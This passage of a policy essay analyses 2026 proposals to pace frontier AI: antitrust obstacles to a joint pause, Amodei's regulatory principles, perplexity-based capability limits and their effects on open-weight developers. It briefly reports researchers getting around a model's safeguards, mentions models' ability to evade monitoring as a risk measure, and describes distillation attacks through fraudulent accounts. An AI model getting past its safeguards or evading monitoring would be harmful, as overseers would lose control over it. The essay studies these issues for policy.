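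Anthropic's figures give the argument some support. At each release, the company asks Claude to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, although Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

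These results show that some parts of research have become much faster, but the leader's overall progress may have accelerated far less. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold gain as a speedup in real training. Its models also remain weaker at choosing what to do next. At moments the company selected because a researcher had taken a wrong turn, a Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggested next step 64% of the time. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time when the researcher's move had been good. Human code review had also become a new bottleneck. Followers use AI in their own research too, so a general acceleration does not necessarily favour the leader.

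Full automation would strengthen the case. Favaro and Clark expect that progress would then depend on the supply of compute and how efficiently labs used it, so the companies with the most chips would have a lasting advantage. At a meeting of AI researchers, executives and academics in San Francisco on 30 June, Heath (2026, *The AI frontier is closing*) found overwhelming concern, even without a pause, that power was too concentrated at the frontier labs.

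A slowdown would not automatically prevent the gap from widening. Take again the leader at 100 and the follower at 94, with automated research doubling only the leader's speed, to two points a month. The result after a year depends on how the limit works:

| Limit | Leader after 12 months | Follower after 12 months | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 124 | 106 | 18 |
| Each developer slows to three-quarters of its own speed | 118 | 103 | 15 |
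| Nobody may gain more than one point a month | 112 | 106 | 6 |
| Nobody may gain more than half a point a month | 106 | 100 | 6 |

If everyone slows by the same proportion, the gap still more than doubles. A cap on monthly gains affects the fastest developer first and stops the gap from growing. Amodei does not choose between the two in outlining his second step, although the choice matters a great deal to followers. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei proposed a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement in a second essay in November.

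If the leader returns to its doubled speed when a temporary limit ends, the gap will start growing again, a year later than it would have without the limit. To prevent this, followers would need to acquire comparable research tools during the slowdown.

In June, Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who favours open access to the technology, proposed a rule that would have given them those tools. The lab with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could (post reproduced in Willison, 2026). Howard accused Anthropic of doing the opposite by using its best model for such work and promising to sabotage outsiders who tried. He opposed slowing AI down, but argued that a leading lab that claimed to want a slowdown could start by giving up its own advantage.

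The frontier could still advance under Howard's rule, although he wrote that it would not. A follower could use the top model to build a better one, but it would then become the leader and have to stop using its own model. The leader could also continue its research with older models. Progress would probably be slower, though, and the gap between labs would be smaller. The rule also creates a safety risk, because the most capable model would have to be available to everyone, including people who might misuse it. Anthropic could therefore refuse the rule on safety grounds, but refusing would also protect its lead.

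### Motive and effect

Karpf objects to the proposals even though he believes Amodei is sincere. His complaint about their effect would hold even if nobody at Anthropic had considered the share price.

Pause proposals from people with no AI company to protect face the same charge. The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders's AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* attacks a pause proposed by Senator Sanders, a longstanding critic of large corporations. It compares the plan to India's decades of industrial licensing, when big firms hired lawyers and cultivated officials until their ability to get licences gave them an advantage over smaller competitors. The comparison fits a permanent licensing system better than a temporary halt, because firms need time to learn how to work such a system.

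The case for or against a slowdown also depends on more than its effect on competition. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, took the risk of losing control of AI seriously but saw the Hugging Face incident as a reason to improve testing environments, not to pause. It argued that defenders need frontier-level models to stay ahead of attackers. If better testing would be enough, a slowdown would have little benefit to offset its harms, even if the labs calling for it are sincere.

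Of the labs' proposals, the June pause would do the most to preserve the existing order, because it would stop the leading companies and their closest rivals where they stood. Amodei's second step would do less because it lets everyone keep improving and, without the third step, would probably weaken the American leaders against their Chinese competitors.

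## Who would set the pace: an antitrust exemption, outside evaluators and a regulator

Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk violating American antitrust law, so the labs that asked for a slower pace in 2026 cannot safely agree on one among themselves. They need either an antitrust exemption or a statute that sets the pace. An exemption would let willing labs slow down together and leave other firms free to continue. A statute could also bind firms that never agreed, and it would give a public body, or private evaluators working under one, the power to decide which firms may continue.

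### Why an agreed pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. A few kinds are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are the standard example. Felstead points out that a joint pause has the same form, because rival labs would promise one another not to build or sell new models.

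The antitrust risk depends on how the labs arrange to stop. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other developers stop work on similar models until the danger is under control. Felstead compares several versions of this scheme. If each lab decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk. If each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a pact, but one lab's failed test still holds back another lab's product. A formal pact between the labs carries the most risk, because the commitments, notices, checks and penalties that would make a pause work would also prove an illegal agreement.

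Courts may not accept safety as a defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competitive bidding and argued that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. AI labs could reply that their case is different because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from them. Felstead thinks a court might view monitored pauses triggered by tests more favourably, but a lab would have to risk years of litigation to find out. Losing defendants pay triple damages, and state attorneys general can sue even when the federal government chooses not to.

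Fear of antitrust scrutiny may also discourage milder cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that labs may avoid joint testing, shared information and pooled resources for this reason, even though these could reduce catastrophic risks.

### The exemption and its critics

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration called the request "moat-digging". Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law together with the Department of Justice. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, he doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while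 seeking permission to agree on limits.

Some senators have backed a much narrower exemption. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes a bipartisan July bill from Senators Banks and Schiff that would exempt labs from antitrust law when they share information about threats. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators also tried to put a narrow exemption into the annual defence bill. An exemption for sharing threat information would not cover a pause, because it would not let labs agree on when to train or release a model.

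In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and instead offer a way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, argues more broadly against special treatment in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She argues that labs can share safety information without colluding, and that collusion would weaken the pressure of legal liability. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has reason to build safer products, and investors have reason to avoid it if it does not. If the big labs could act as a cartel, she writes, they would escape that pressure and gain political power.

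Liability works best for harms that a company can survive and pay for. Lawsuits made cars safer, as Teachout notes, because carmakers were still in business when the victims sued. Lawsuits would do less to deter a lab from risking a disaster so large that it could never pay the damages, and supporters of a pause fear disasters of that size. Her point that investors avoid products with high liability is also hard to reconcile with 2026, when investors put huge sums into companies whose own leaders warned of catastrophe.

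The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects the views of antitrust experts on agreements to slow down for safety. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the enforcement agencies. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that an exemption written by Congress might soon be out of date, while an agency can easily amend or withdraw its guidance. A lab can already ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a planned arrangement. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise argues that existing avenues leave more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests.

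These avenues are probably enough for joint testing and shared warnings. They offer less protection for a pause, because a letter from the department does not stop a state attorney general or a customer from suing. Congress could fix this without a general exemption. An article in Lawfare suggests safe harbours for safety collaboration, or a law modelled on the existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information.

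### When a joint pause pays

Antitrust law distrusts agreements like a pause because they can be profitable whatever their purpose. Suppose that three labs, A, B and C, consider stopping the training of new models for a year. Each would save its training budget. Each would also forgo growth, meaning the profit that better models would have brought in from new customers and new uses, and would lose some profit on sales to firms outside the agreement. The example ignores the customers whom the three would have taken from one another, on the assumption that those gains and losses cancel out. A joint pause then pays a lab when:

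training costs saved > growth forgone + sales lost to outsiders

The figures below, in billions of dollars, are illustrative and do not describe real companies.

| Lab | Training costs saved | Growth forgone | Sales lost to outsiders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 12 | 4 | +4 |
| B | 16 | 9 | 3 | +4 |
| C | 12 | 5 | 2 | +5 |

All three labs gain from the agreement, together earning an extra $13 billion in a year in which their customers get no new models. If A stopped alone, it would also lose sales to B and C. If those lost sales cost it $10 billion, A would end the year $6 billion worse off, instead of $4 billion better off under the agreement.

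The profit disappears quickly when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +4 | +4 | +5 |
| Outsiders take twice as much | 0 | +1 | +3 |
| Outsiders take three times as much | −4 | −2 | +1 |
| Growth forgone is half as large again | −2 | −0.5 | +2.5 |
| Half the training budget is already committed | −6 | −4 | −1 |

Lab A, the market leader, does worst in every changed case because it has the most growth to lose, so it would be the hardest of the three to keep in the agreement. The last row may be closest to the labs' real position, since they order chips and data centres well in advance.

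The length of the pause matters as well, because a leader could gain from a short pause but lose from a long one. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one in early December. Suppose that outsiders take three months to catch up with A, and that A loses nothing to them before then and $2 billion a month afterward. A saves about $1.7 billion a month on training and forgoes $1 billion a month in growth, so it is about $2 billion ahead after three months. By the middle of the fifth month it has lost that gain, and after a year it is about $10 billion behind.

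These calculations don't include safety. A lab that feared a catastrophe might accept a loss, which would make its motives easier to trust. A pause that is profitable for its members deserves more suspicion, but it might still prevent a disaster.

A statute that also stopped the outsiders would remove the lost sales and raise the results to $8 billion, $7 billion and $7 billion, giving the three labs a further $9 billion at the outsiders' expense. The stronger the outsiders are, the more the leaders would gain from a law that binds everyone than from an exemption that binds only them. A statute would also largely remove their legal problem because companies that obey a binding mandate are not conspiring, as Felstead explains.

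### Amodei's five principles

Before he wrote about pacing, Amodei had already called for legislation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June. He compared frontier models to airliners, which cannot fly passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified their design. He wanted mandatory tests for models above a threshold of training compute, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks in those areas.

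By late November, Amodei had expanded his plan to propose five principles for a federal law, though he still thought that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes these principles and notes that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
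| Risk assessment | Companies assess a frontier model whenever they start to train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | The government or licensed testers examine models and can block both release and internal training |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside the labs with the access of employees, on the model of bank supervisors |
| Speed limit | Companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one |
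| Pacing | Companies may not train or deploy models beyond set levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match |

The speed limit could change the order of the labs the most, depending on its wording. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days. Suppose a leader is 90 days ahead of its nearest rival and finishes a new model on the first day of the year. Under a 90-day wait, it cannot use the model in its research until day 90, when the rival finishes an equally good one. If the wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, the rival can use its model immediately, and the leader loses its advantage in research tools. If every developer must wait after each big improvement of its own, the rival cannot start until day 180, and the leader keeps its advantage.

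Under the fifth principle, the first lab to pass the safety test could continue while its rivals had to stay below the threshold. A lab with a large safety staff would probably pass first. This may be good policy, since it gives every lab a reason to invest in safety, but it could also extend an existing lead.

Anthropic has adopted parts of the plan on its own. When a model advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. It has delayed the pretraining of its next model from November until at least January, and it has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. More than 100 technical staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards, joining dozens who had already moved. The company can end these experiments, and its 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days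 it wants for everyone. Even so, the experiments are better evidence of its sincerity than the conditional promises it made in June and September, because the company gives something up while its rivals carry on. Investors did not seem worried. Parekh reports that Anthropic's newly listed shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news.

A law is still some way off. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, reports that members of the Congress elected in November want to regulate AI, but the president, who prefers light regulation, could veto any bill.

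### What evaluators and regulators would gain

Each route would give someone new power. If labs rely on guidance, the Department of Justice and the FTC would decide case by case which forms of cooperation to tolerate. Under Amodei's principles, a testing body could stop a company from releasing or even training a model. Amodei left open in June whether that body should be a government agency or a set of private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Private testers would gain customers, because the law would require every frontier company to use them.

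Anthropic is already working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps across the industry. In his September essay, he offered evaluators desks, badges and laptops, and named METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, as an example. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, replied that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", according to The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). Its columnist, Erick Erickson, says Anthropic's model Claude wrote almost all of the piece, so its more detailed claims about funding need checking elsewhere. But Erickson's question about who hires the evaluators is fair.

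Bank supervisors, whom Amodei takes as a model for outside evaluators, work for public agencies, and a bank cannot replace them with more lenient ones. An evaluator invited in by a lab, by contrast, depends on the lab's goodwill. Private testers would have a similar problem if the labs chose and paid them, because a tester that often blocked models would lose customers to one that seldom did. A public agency would not have this problem, but it may have trouble hiring people who understand frontier models, and many people with that expertise have worked at the labs or hope to.

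Industry bodies could also set rules. Google DeepMind has proposed an industry standards body, and OpenAI called on 21 September for international technical standards led by the United States, as Mills reports. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts thought a standard-setting organisation might address safety within existing antitrust law. Such a body would know the technology well, but its members would be writing rules for their future competitors, so it matters a great deal whether small developers, customers and independent researchers have votes. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, argues for oversight that makes the labs' decisions serve the public interest, and Karpf also asks whether the industry should police itself.

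Amodei's June proposal would let the regulator block a model only over the four named risks, and it called for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the November essay, Amodei adds that states should be free to pass stricter rules in most areas and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued.

This partly answers Teachout's objections. In September she accused AI companies of seeking a single regulator, immunity from antitrust law and freedom from state laws. She would spread enforcement among many parties, including state attorneys general, private plaintiffs and whistleblowers, so that others could still hold a company to account if it captured the federal regulator. Amodei's version would keep many of those enforcers. A small company might then have to follow several sets of state rules, which a large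 one can more easily afford, although his federal law would not apply to firms far from the frontier.

### Perplexity and the choice of yardstick

A limit on capability requires a way to measure it, and whether a model exceeds the limit can depend on the measure used. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for such a limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they wanted labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as confidence in the safeguards grows.

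The measure came from Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed perplexity eight days earlier. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token, a word or a fragment of a word. To test it, researchers record the probability that the model assigned to each token that actually came next in a new text. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

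L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

N is the number of tokens in the text. With natural logarithms, perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, L. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1, and one that always gave it a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Lower scores are better, so a limit would forbid labs from going below a certain score.

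The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss on its own unpublished code was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, and that its models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. Under Pachocki's plan, labs would not cross a first limit until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reached an agreed milestone.

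Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Labs can shift the number by changing how they train or test. A limit on pretraining would also push labs to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thought might be more dangerous.

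oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives loss figures for four OpenAI models together with their scores on Anthropic's capability index, on which higher is better. The last two columns below apply two hypothetical limits, one that forbids a loss under 0.90 and one that forbids an index score over 140.

| Model | Loss | Capability index | Limit on loss | Limit on the index |
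|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed | Allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Forbidden | Allowed |

The limit on loss would stop GPT-4.5 and allow o3, which scores 12 points higher on the index. The limit on the index would stop o3 and allow GPT-4.5. Loss also doesn't reflect the differences between Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

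A limit on loss would therefore constrain a lab that improves mainly through better pretraining sooner than one that relies on reinforcement learning. A limit on training compute, such as the threshold in Amodei's June proposal, would constrain the labs that use the most compute and might miss a trailing lab that used its chips more efficiently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who for this reason preferred perplexity to compute alone, though they were unsure it was the right measure for pacing.

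A limit on perplexity would slow capability gains rather than stop them, because models can improve at a fixed loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity have gained capability about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. In the earlier example of a leader at 100 and a follower at 94, each gaining a point a month, a limit that binds only the leader would slow it to 0.52 points a month, and the follower would catch up in about a year. With Ivanov's range of 35% to 75%, catching up would take between nine months and two years. If the follower hits the same perplexity limit before it draws level, it also slows and the remaining gap lasts. Ivanov warns that the estimate may not carry over to closed models, and labs under a limit would have a strong reason to improve reinforcement learning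 faster than they have so far.

Comparing the labs is harder still, because each measures loss on its own private code. The same number therefore means different things at OpenAI and Anthropic, and outsiders can compare only how quickly the scores fall. A lab whose code was more predictable would get lower scores and reach a common limit sooner. An independent evaluator could solve this by testing every lab on the same secret text. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays name no outside verifier, whereas Kaplan's reply brings in embedded evaluators. Kaplan also favours several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Several measures are harder to cheat than one, but whoever decided how to weigh them would have great influence over which lab had to stop.

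OpenAI probably did not choose perplexity to hold Anthropic back, since it could not compare the two labs' scores when it made the proposal. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood. Altman and Brockman also wrote that in September OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models "at a real competitive cost". Pachocki's plan may also have a legal advantage. As Kaplan describes it, each lab would adopt the limits individually, and separate decisions are safer under antitrust law than an agreement. But labs that publicly invite one another to adopt the same limit come closer to an agreement than labs that simply stop, and a court might not treat their decisions as separate.

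### Would temporary powers end?

Opponents of a pause often argue that regulators will keep any power they receive for an emergency. The usual answer is a sunset clause, which ends a power on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. Such clauses have a mixed record. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress widened the government's power to demand business records and set the change to expire at the end of 2005. It renewed the power repeatedly and let it lapse only in 2020. The law on independent counsels, who investigated senior officials, also had an expiry date. Congress let it lapse for good in 1999, after investigations had hurt presidents of both parties.

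Whether a pause is renewed depends partly on who profits from it because, on Stigler's account, the few firms that profit from a rule lobby hardest to keep it. In the example of the three labs, a pause that earned them $13 billion a year would give them both a reason to lobby for renewal and the money to do it. If the pause lost them money, these rich firms would oppose it instead, and it could end too soon. A sunset clause therefore protects better against entrenching the leaders if Congress also removes their profit from the pause, for example by letting followers rise to the leaders' level.

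An end date is also a poor match for the danger, as Altman complained of the 2023 letter, because the safety problem may still be unsolved when the date arrives. Pachocki's milestone avoids this, but it may never be reached, or a lab may announce that it has reached it. A date and a milestone could be combined. The power to block models could expire after, say, two years, and before renewing it Congress could require a report from a body that neither enforces the limit nor earns money from testing. The agencies can withdraw antitrust guidance without a vote in Congress, which makes the guidance easier to end but also makes it easier for a new administration to turn against companies that relied on it.

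Governments can prepare for a pause without taking emergency powers. Winter and Bullock warn in *Radical Optionality* that if governments start building capacity only when the risks are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. Expert staff, secure testing facilities and incident reports would give a government the means to act, and none of them requires the power to stop a training run. A regulator that already understood the models would also depend less on the labs' advice.

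Court review would protect a company from an arbitrary order, but it may come too late to preserve the company's position. The leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Parekh's account of the November essay, and an appeal against a government agency can take longer. A lab that lost three months to a mistaken order could win its case and still have lost its lead. An independent panel that had to rule within days would reduce this risk. Small developers would need it at least as much as the leaders, because they have less money to sustain them while they wait.

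## Open-weight developers and the charge of exclusion

Developers who publish their weights have the hardest time following rules on testing and pacing, because they cannot withdraw a model after release. Their interests became a political issue in July 2026, when a Chinese company released an open model nearly as capable as the best American ones.

### Kimi K3 and the dispute in Washington

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) describes K3 as the largest open-weight language model then available, with 2.7 trillion parameters. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model this strong until early 2027. K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tests. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable.

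Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable and of training K3 on Nvidia chips that American rules keep out of China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Press reports suggested that the administration might ban Chinese open models, but a White House official called this "baseless speculation".

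Huang led an open letter against restrictions, which Microsoft (2026) published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on 24 July. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Meta, Amazon, IBM and the French developer Mistral. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", to give start-ups and researchers more access to compute, and to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying. They accepted that a developer loses control of its weights once it releases them. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, which left Anthropic the only frontier lab that had declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). OpenAI's signature was somewhat surprising because Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had just described both labs as warning Washington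 about powerful open models.

The Little Tech Association, a new group of nearly 200 start-ups, wrote to President Trump separately. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley* quotes one member, Suhail Doshi, who predicted "hundreds of companies that instantly die" if the government banned Chinese open models and said the survivors would have to buy from Anthropic. Doshi was guessing at the number and has an interest in the outcome, but the prices show why start-ups were alarmed. A firm that switched from K3 to Fable would pay more than three times as much per output token, and one that switched from the cheaper DeepSeek V4 would pay 57 times as much.

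Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would shield American AI companies from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

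This did not satisfy his critics. In *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026), Li Yang, a columnist for the state newspaper China Daily, accused Amodei of using security arguments to defend a closed-source monopoly. David Sacks, among others, had already warned of regulatory capture. Amodei's measures would indeed slow some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors, even without a ban.

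Supporters of open models had commercial interests too. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi points out that Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models and none is strong enough to develop its own chips. Several signatories, such as Amazon and Microsoft, rent out servers that customers use to run open models. Artzi adds that university research, including his own, depends on open models.

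### Bans, licences and pauses

Most of the arguments made that July were about bans or licensing. People often repeat them against a pause, but not all of them apply to one. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, warned before K3's release that policy could make open models a "permanent second class citizen" (Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*). He was worried about government control over which models developers may release.

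| Claim | Made by | What it opposes |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of start-ups would close | Little Tech Association | A ban on using Chinese models |
| Early restrictions would stifle competition | Signatories of the July letter | Bans and limits on releasing open models |
| Distillation is mostly legitimate | Signatories of the July letter | Broad restrictions on a training technique |
| Open models would become second class | Lambert | Government control of releases |
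| Scrutiny could entrench the largest firms | David Sacks and other critics | Safety rules for releases |
| Progress would move into secret projects | LAION, in 2023 | A pause |

The start-ups' claim changes most when applied to a pause. A ban would take away models that companies already use, whereas under a common halt they would keep every model they had downloaded and miss only later ones, which their competitors would not get either.

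Support for open models is also compatible with support for pacing. OpenAI backed both the letter and the employees' statement on pacing, which, as Willison notes, appeared four days later.

### How a pause could hurt open developers

An open-weight developer cannot obey an order to withdraw a model once it has released the weights. Earlier in 2026 the American government briefly imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic temporarily disabled both products, as ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) recounts. Moonshot could not have done the same with K3 after 27 July. An open-weight developer also cannot monitor what users do with a model or make them install a correction, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes.

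A pause might require labs to suspend any model that turns out to be dangerous. A regulator can approve a closed model provisionally and reverse the decision later. Open weights can't be recalled once they are released, so the regulator will probably be more cautious about approving them. The open developer may therefore wait longer than a closed competitor whose model is equally capable.

Compliance costs are a separate problem for small developers, because some of these costs are the same for a firm of any size. Suppose, for illustration, that a safety law costs every developer $15 million a year for specialist staff, secure facilities and outside auditors, plus $1 million for each model it tests. A firm with annual revenue of $20 billion that tests ten models a year would pay $25 million, or 0.125% of its revenue, while a firm with revenue of $100 million that tests two would pay $17 million,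 or 17%.

| Rule | Large firm pays | Share of revenue | Small firm pays | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule for both | $25 million | 0.125% | $17 million | 17% |
| Public body covers the fixed cost | $10 million | 0.05% | $2 million | 2% |
| Same total, charged in proportion to revenue | $41.8 million | 0.21% | $0.2 million | 0.21% |
| Small firm is below the threshold | $25 million | 0.125% | Nothing | 0% |

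Under the same rule, the large firm pays more money, but the small firm pays a share of its revenue 136 times as large. Open developers are in an even worse position, because many of their users never pay them. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash both told congressional investigators they had paid nothing to the Chinese developers whose models they ran. If publishing the weights cost the small firm in the example half its revenue, compliance would take 34% of what remained.

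A common halt would hurt open developers more directly, by stopping them several months short of the frontier. Moonshot would have been left with an earlier generation of Kimi if development and deployment had halted on 15 July, and with K3 if they had halted in August. Open models might still improve a little during the halt, since anyone can keep training a downloaded model and a regulator would struggle to detect small projects. This would reduce the loss for open developers but also weaken the halt.

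### What followers lose when there is nothing new to distil

A pause could also slow open developers by cutting off their supply of better models to learn from. To distil such a model (the "teacher"), a developer sends it many questions and trains a weaker "student" on the answers, which are most useful when they include the steps of the teacher's reasoning. Labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but the dispute is about copying a competitor's model against its terms of service. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. China denies that its developers have used distillation unfairly.

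*The Distillation Game* (2026) shows how much a small model can gain from training on worked solutions from three commercial models. The experiment used Llama-3.2-3B, an open model with about three billion parameters, and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, and MATH, a harder set of math problems.

| Training given to the student | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
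| Questions and final answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Worked solutions from Gemini | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Worked solutions from Claude | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Worked solutions from GPT | 54.78% | 14.83% |

Seeing the teacher's reasoning accounted for almost all of the student's improvement on the easier problems, but on the harder ones final answers alone produced most of the gain. The result may not carry over to K3, which has about 900 times as many parameters as the student.

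Recent delays in China are better evidence about large models. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an anonymous source who blamed the delay partly on improved safeguards against distillation. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic reported that its safeguards had cut the reasoning outsiders could extract by 90 to 99%. Z.ai still released GLM-5.4, which was built on an existing model, on 23 November, and said a new design let it match models about three times its size or larger. Distillation seems to speed followers up, but they can also make progress without it.

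This loss matters less in a common halt, because followers have stopped too and could not use new outputs. It matters more in a one-sided pause, because a follower that catches up with the halted leader has to find the next improvements itself. Under a ceiling, followers can still learn from the leader's best permitted model until they match it, but the leader can refuse them access to its outputs. A pause meant to let followers catch up could therefore require leaders to license their outputs for training.

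### When open developers gain

A ceiling helps open developers if it is at or above the leaders' level and applies to everyone. In the earlier example of a leader at 100 and a follower at 94, the follower catches up after six months under a ceiling of 100 and after a year under a ceiling of 106. But if the ceiling is 97 and the leader keeps its existing model, the follower can only narrow the gap to three points while the rule lasts.

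Separate ceilings would produce the result Lambert fears. If closed models could rise to 106 and open ones only to 100, open developers would remain six points behind no matter how good their research was. This would be worse for them than a single ceiling of 100, even though it would allow more progress overall.

Under a shared ceiling, the low price of open models would matter more, and competition between the companies that host them might lower it further. Competition had not yet done so when K3's weights came out. Most of the seven hosts on the marketplace OpenRouter charged the same as Moonshot (Willison, 2026). K3's licence may have discouraged discounts, because it requires companies that sell access to the model to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot if their group's revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months.

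A high threshold would protect far more developers than a ceiling. Amodei welcomed industry proposals to test only the most capable models and exempt weaker ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which argues for a middle course on open models, notes that the repository Hugging Face hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models. Very few are near the frontier. A rule limited to the frontier would cover Moonshot, Z.ai and a few others, and exempt nearly everyone else.

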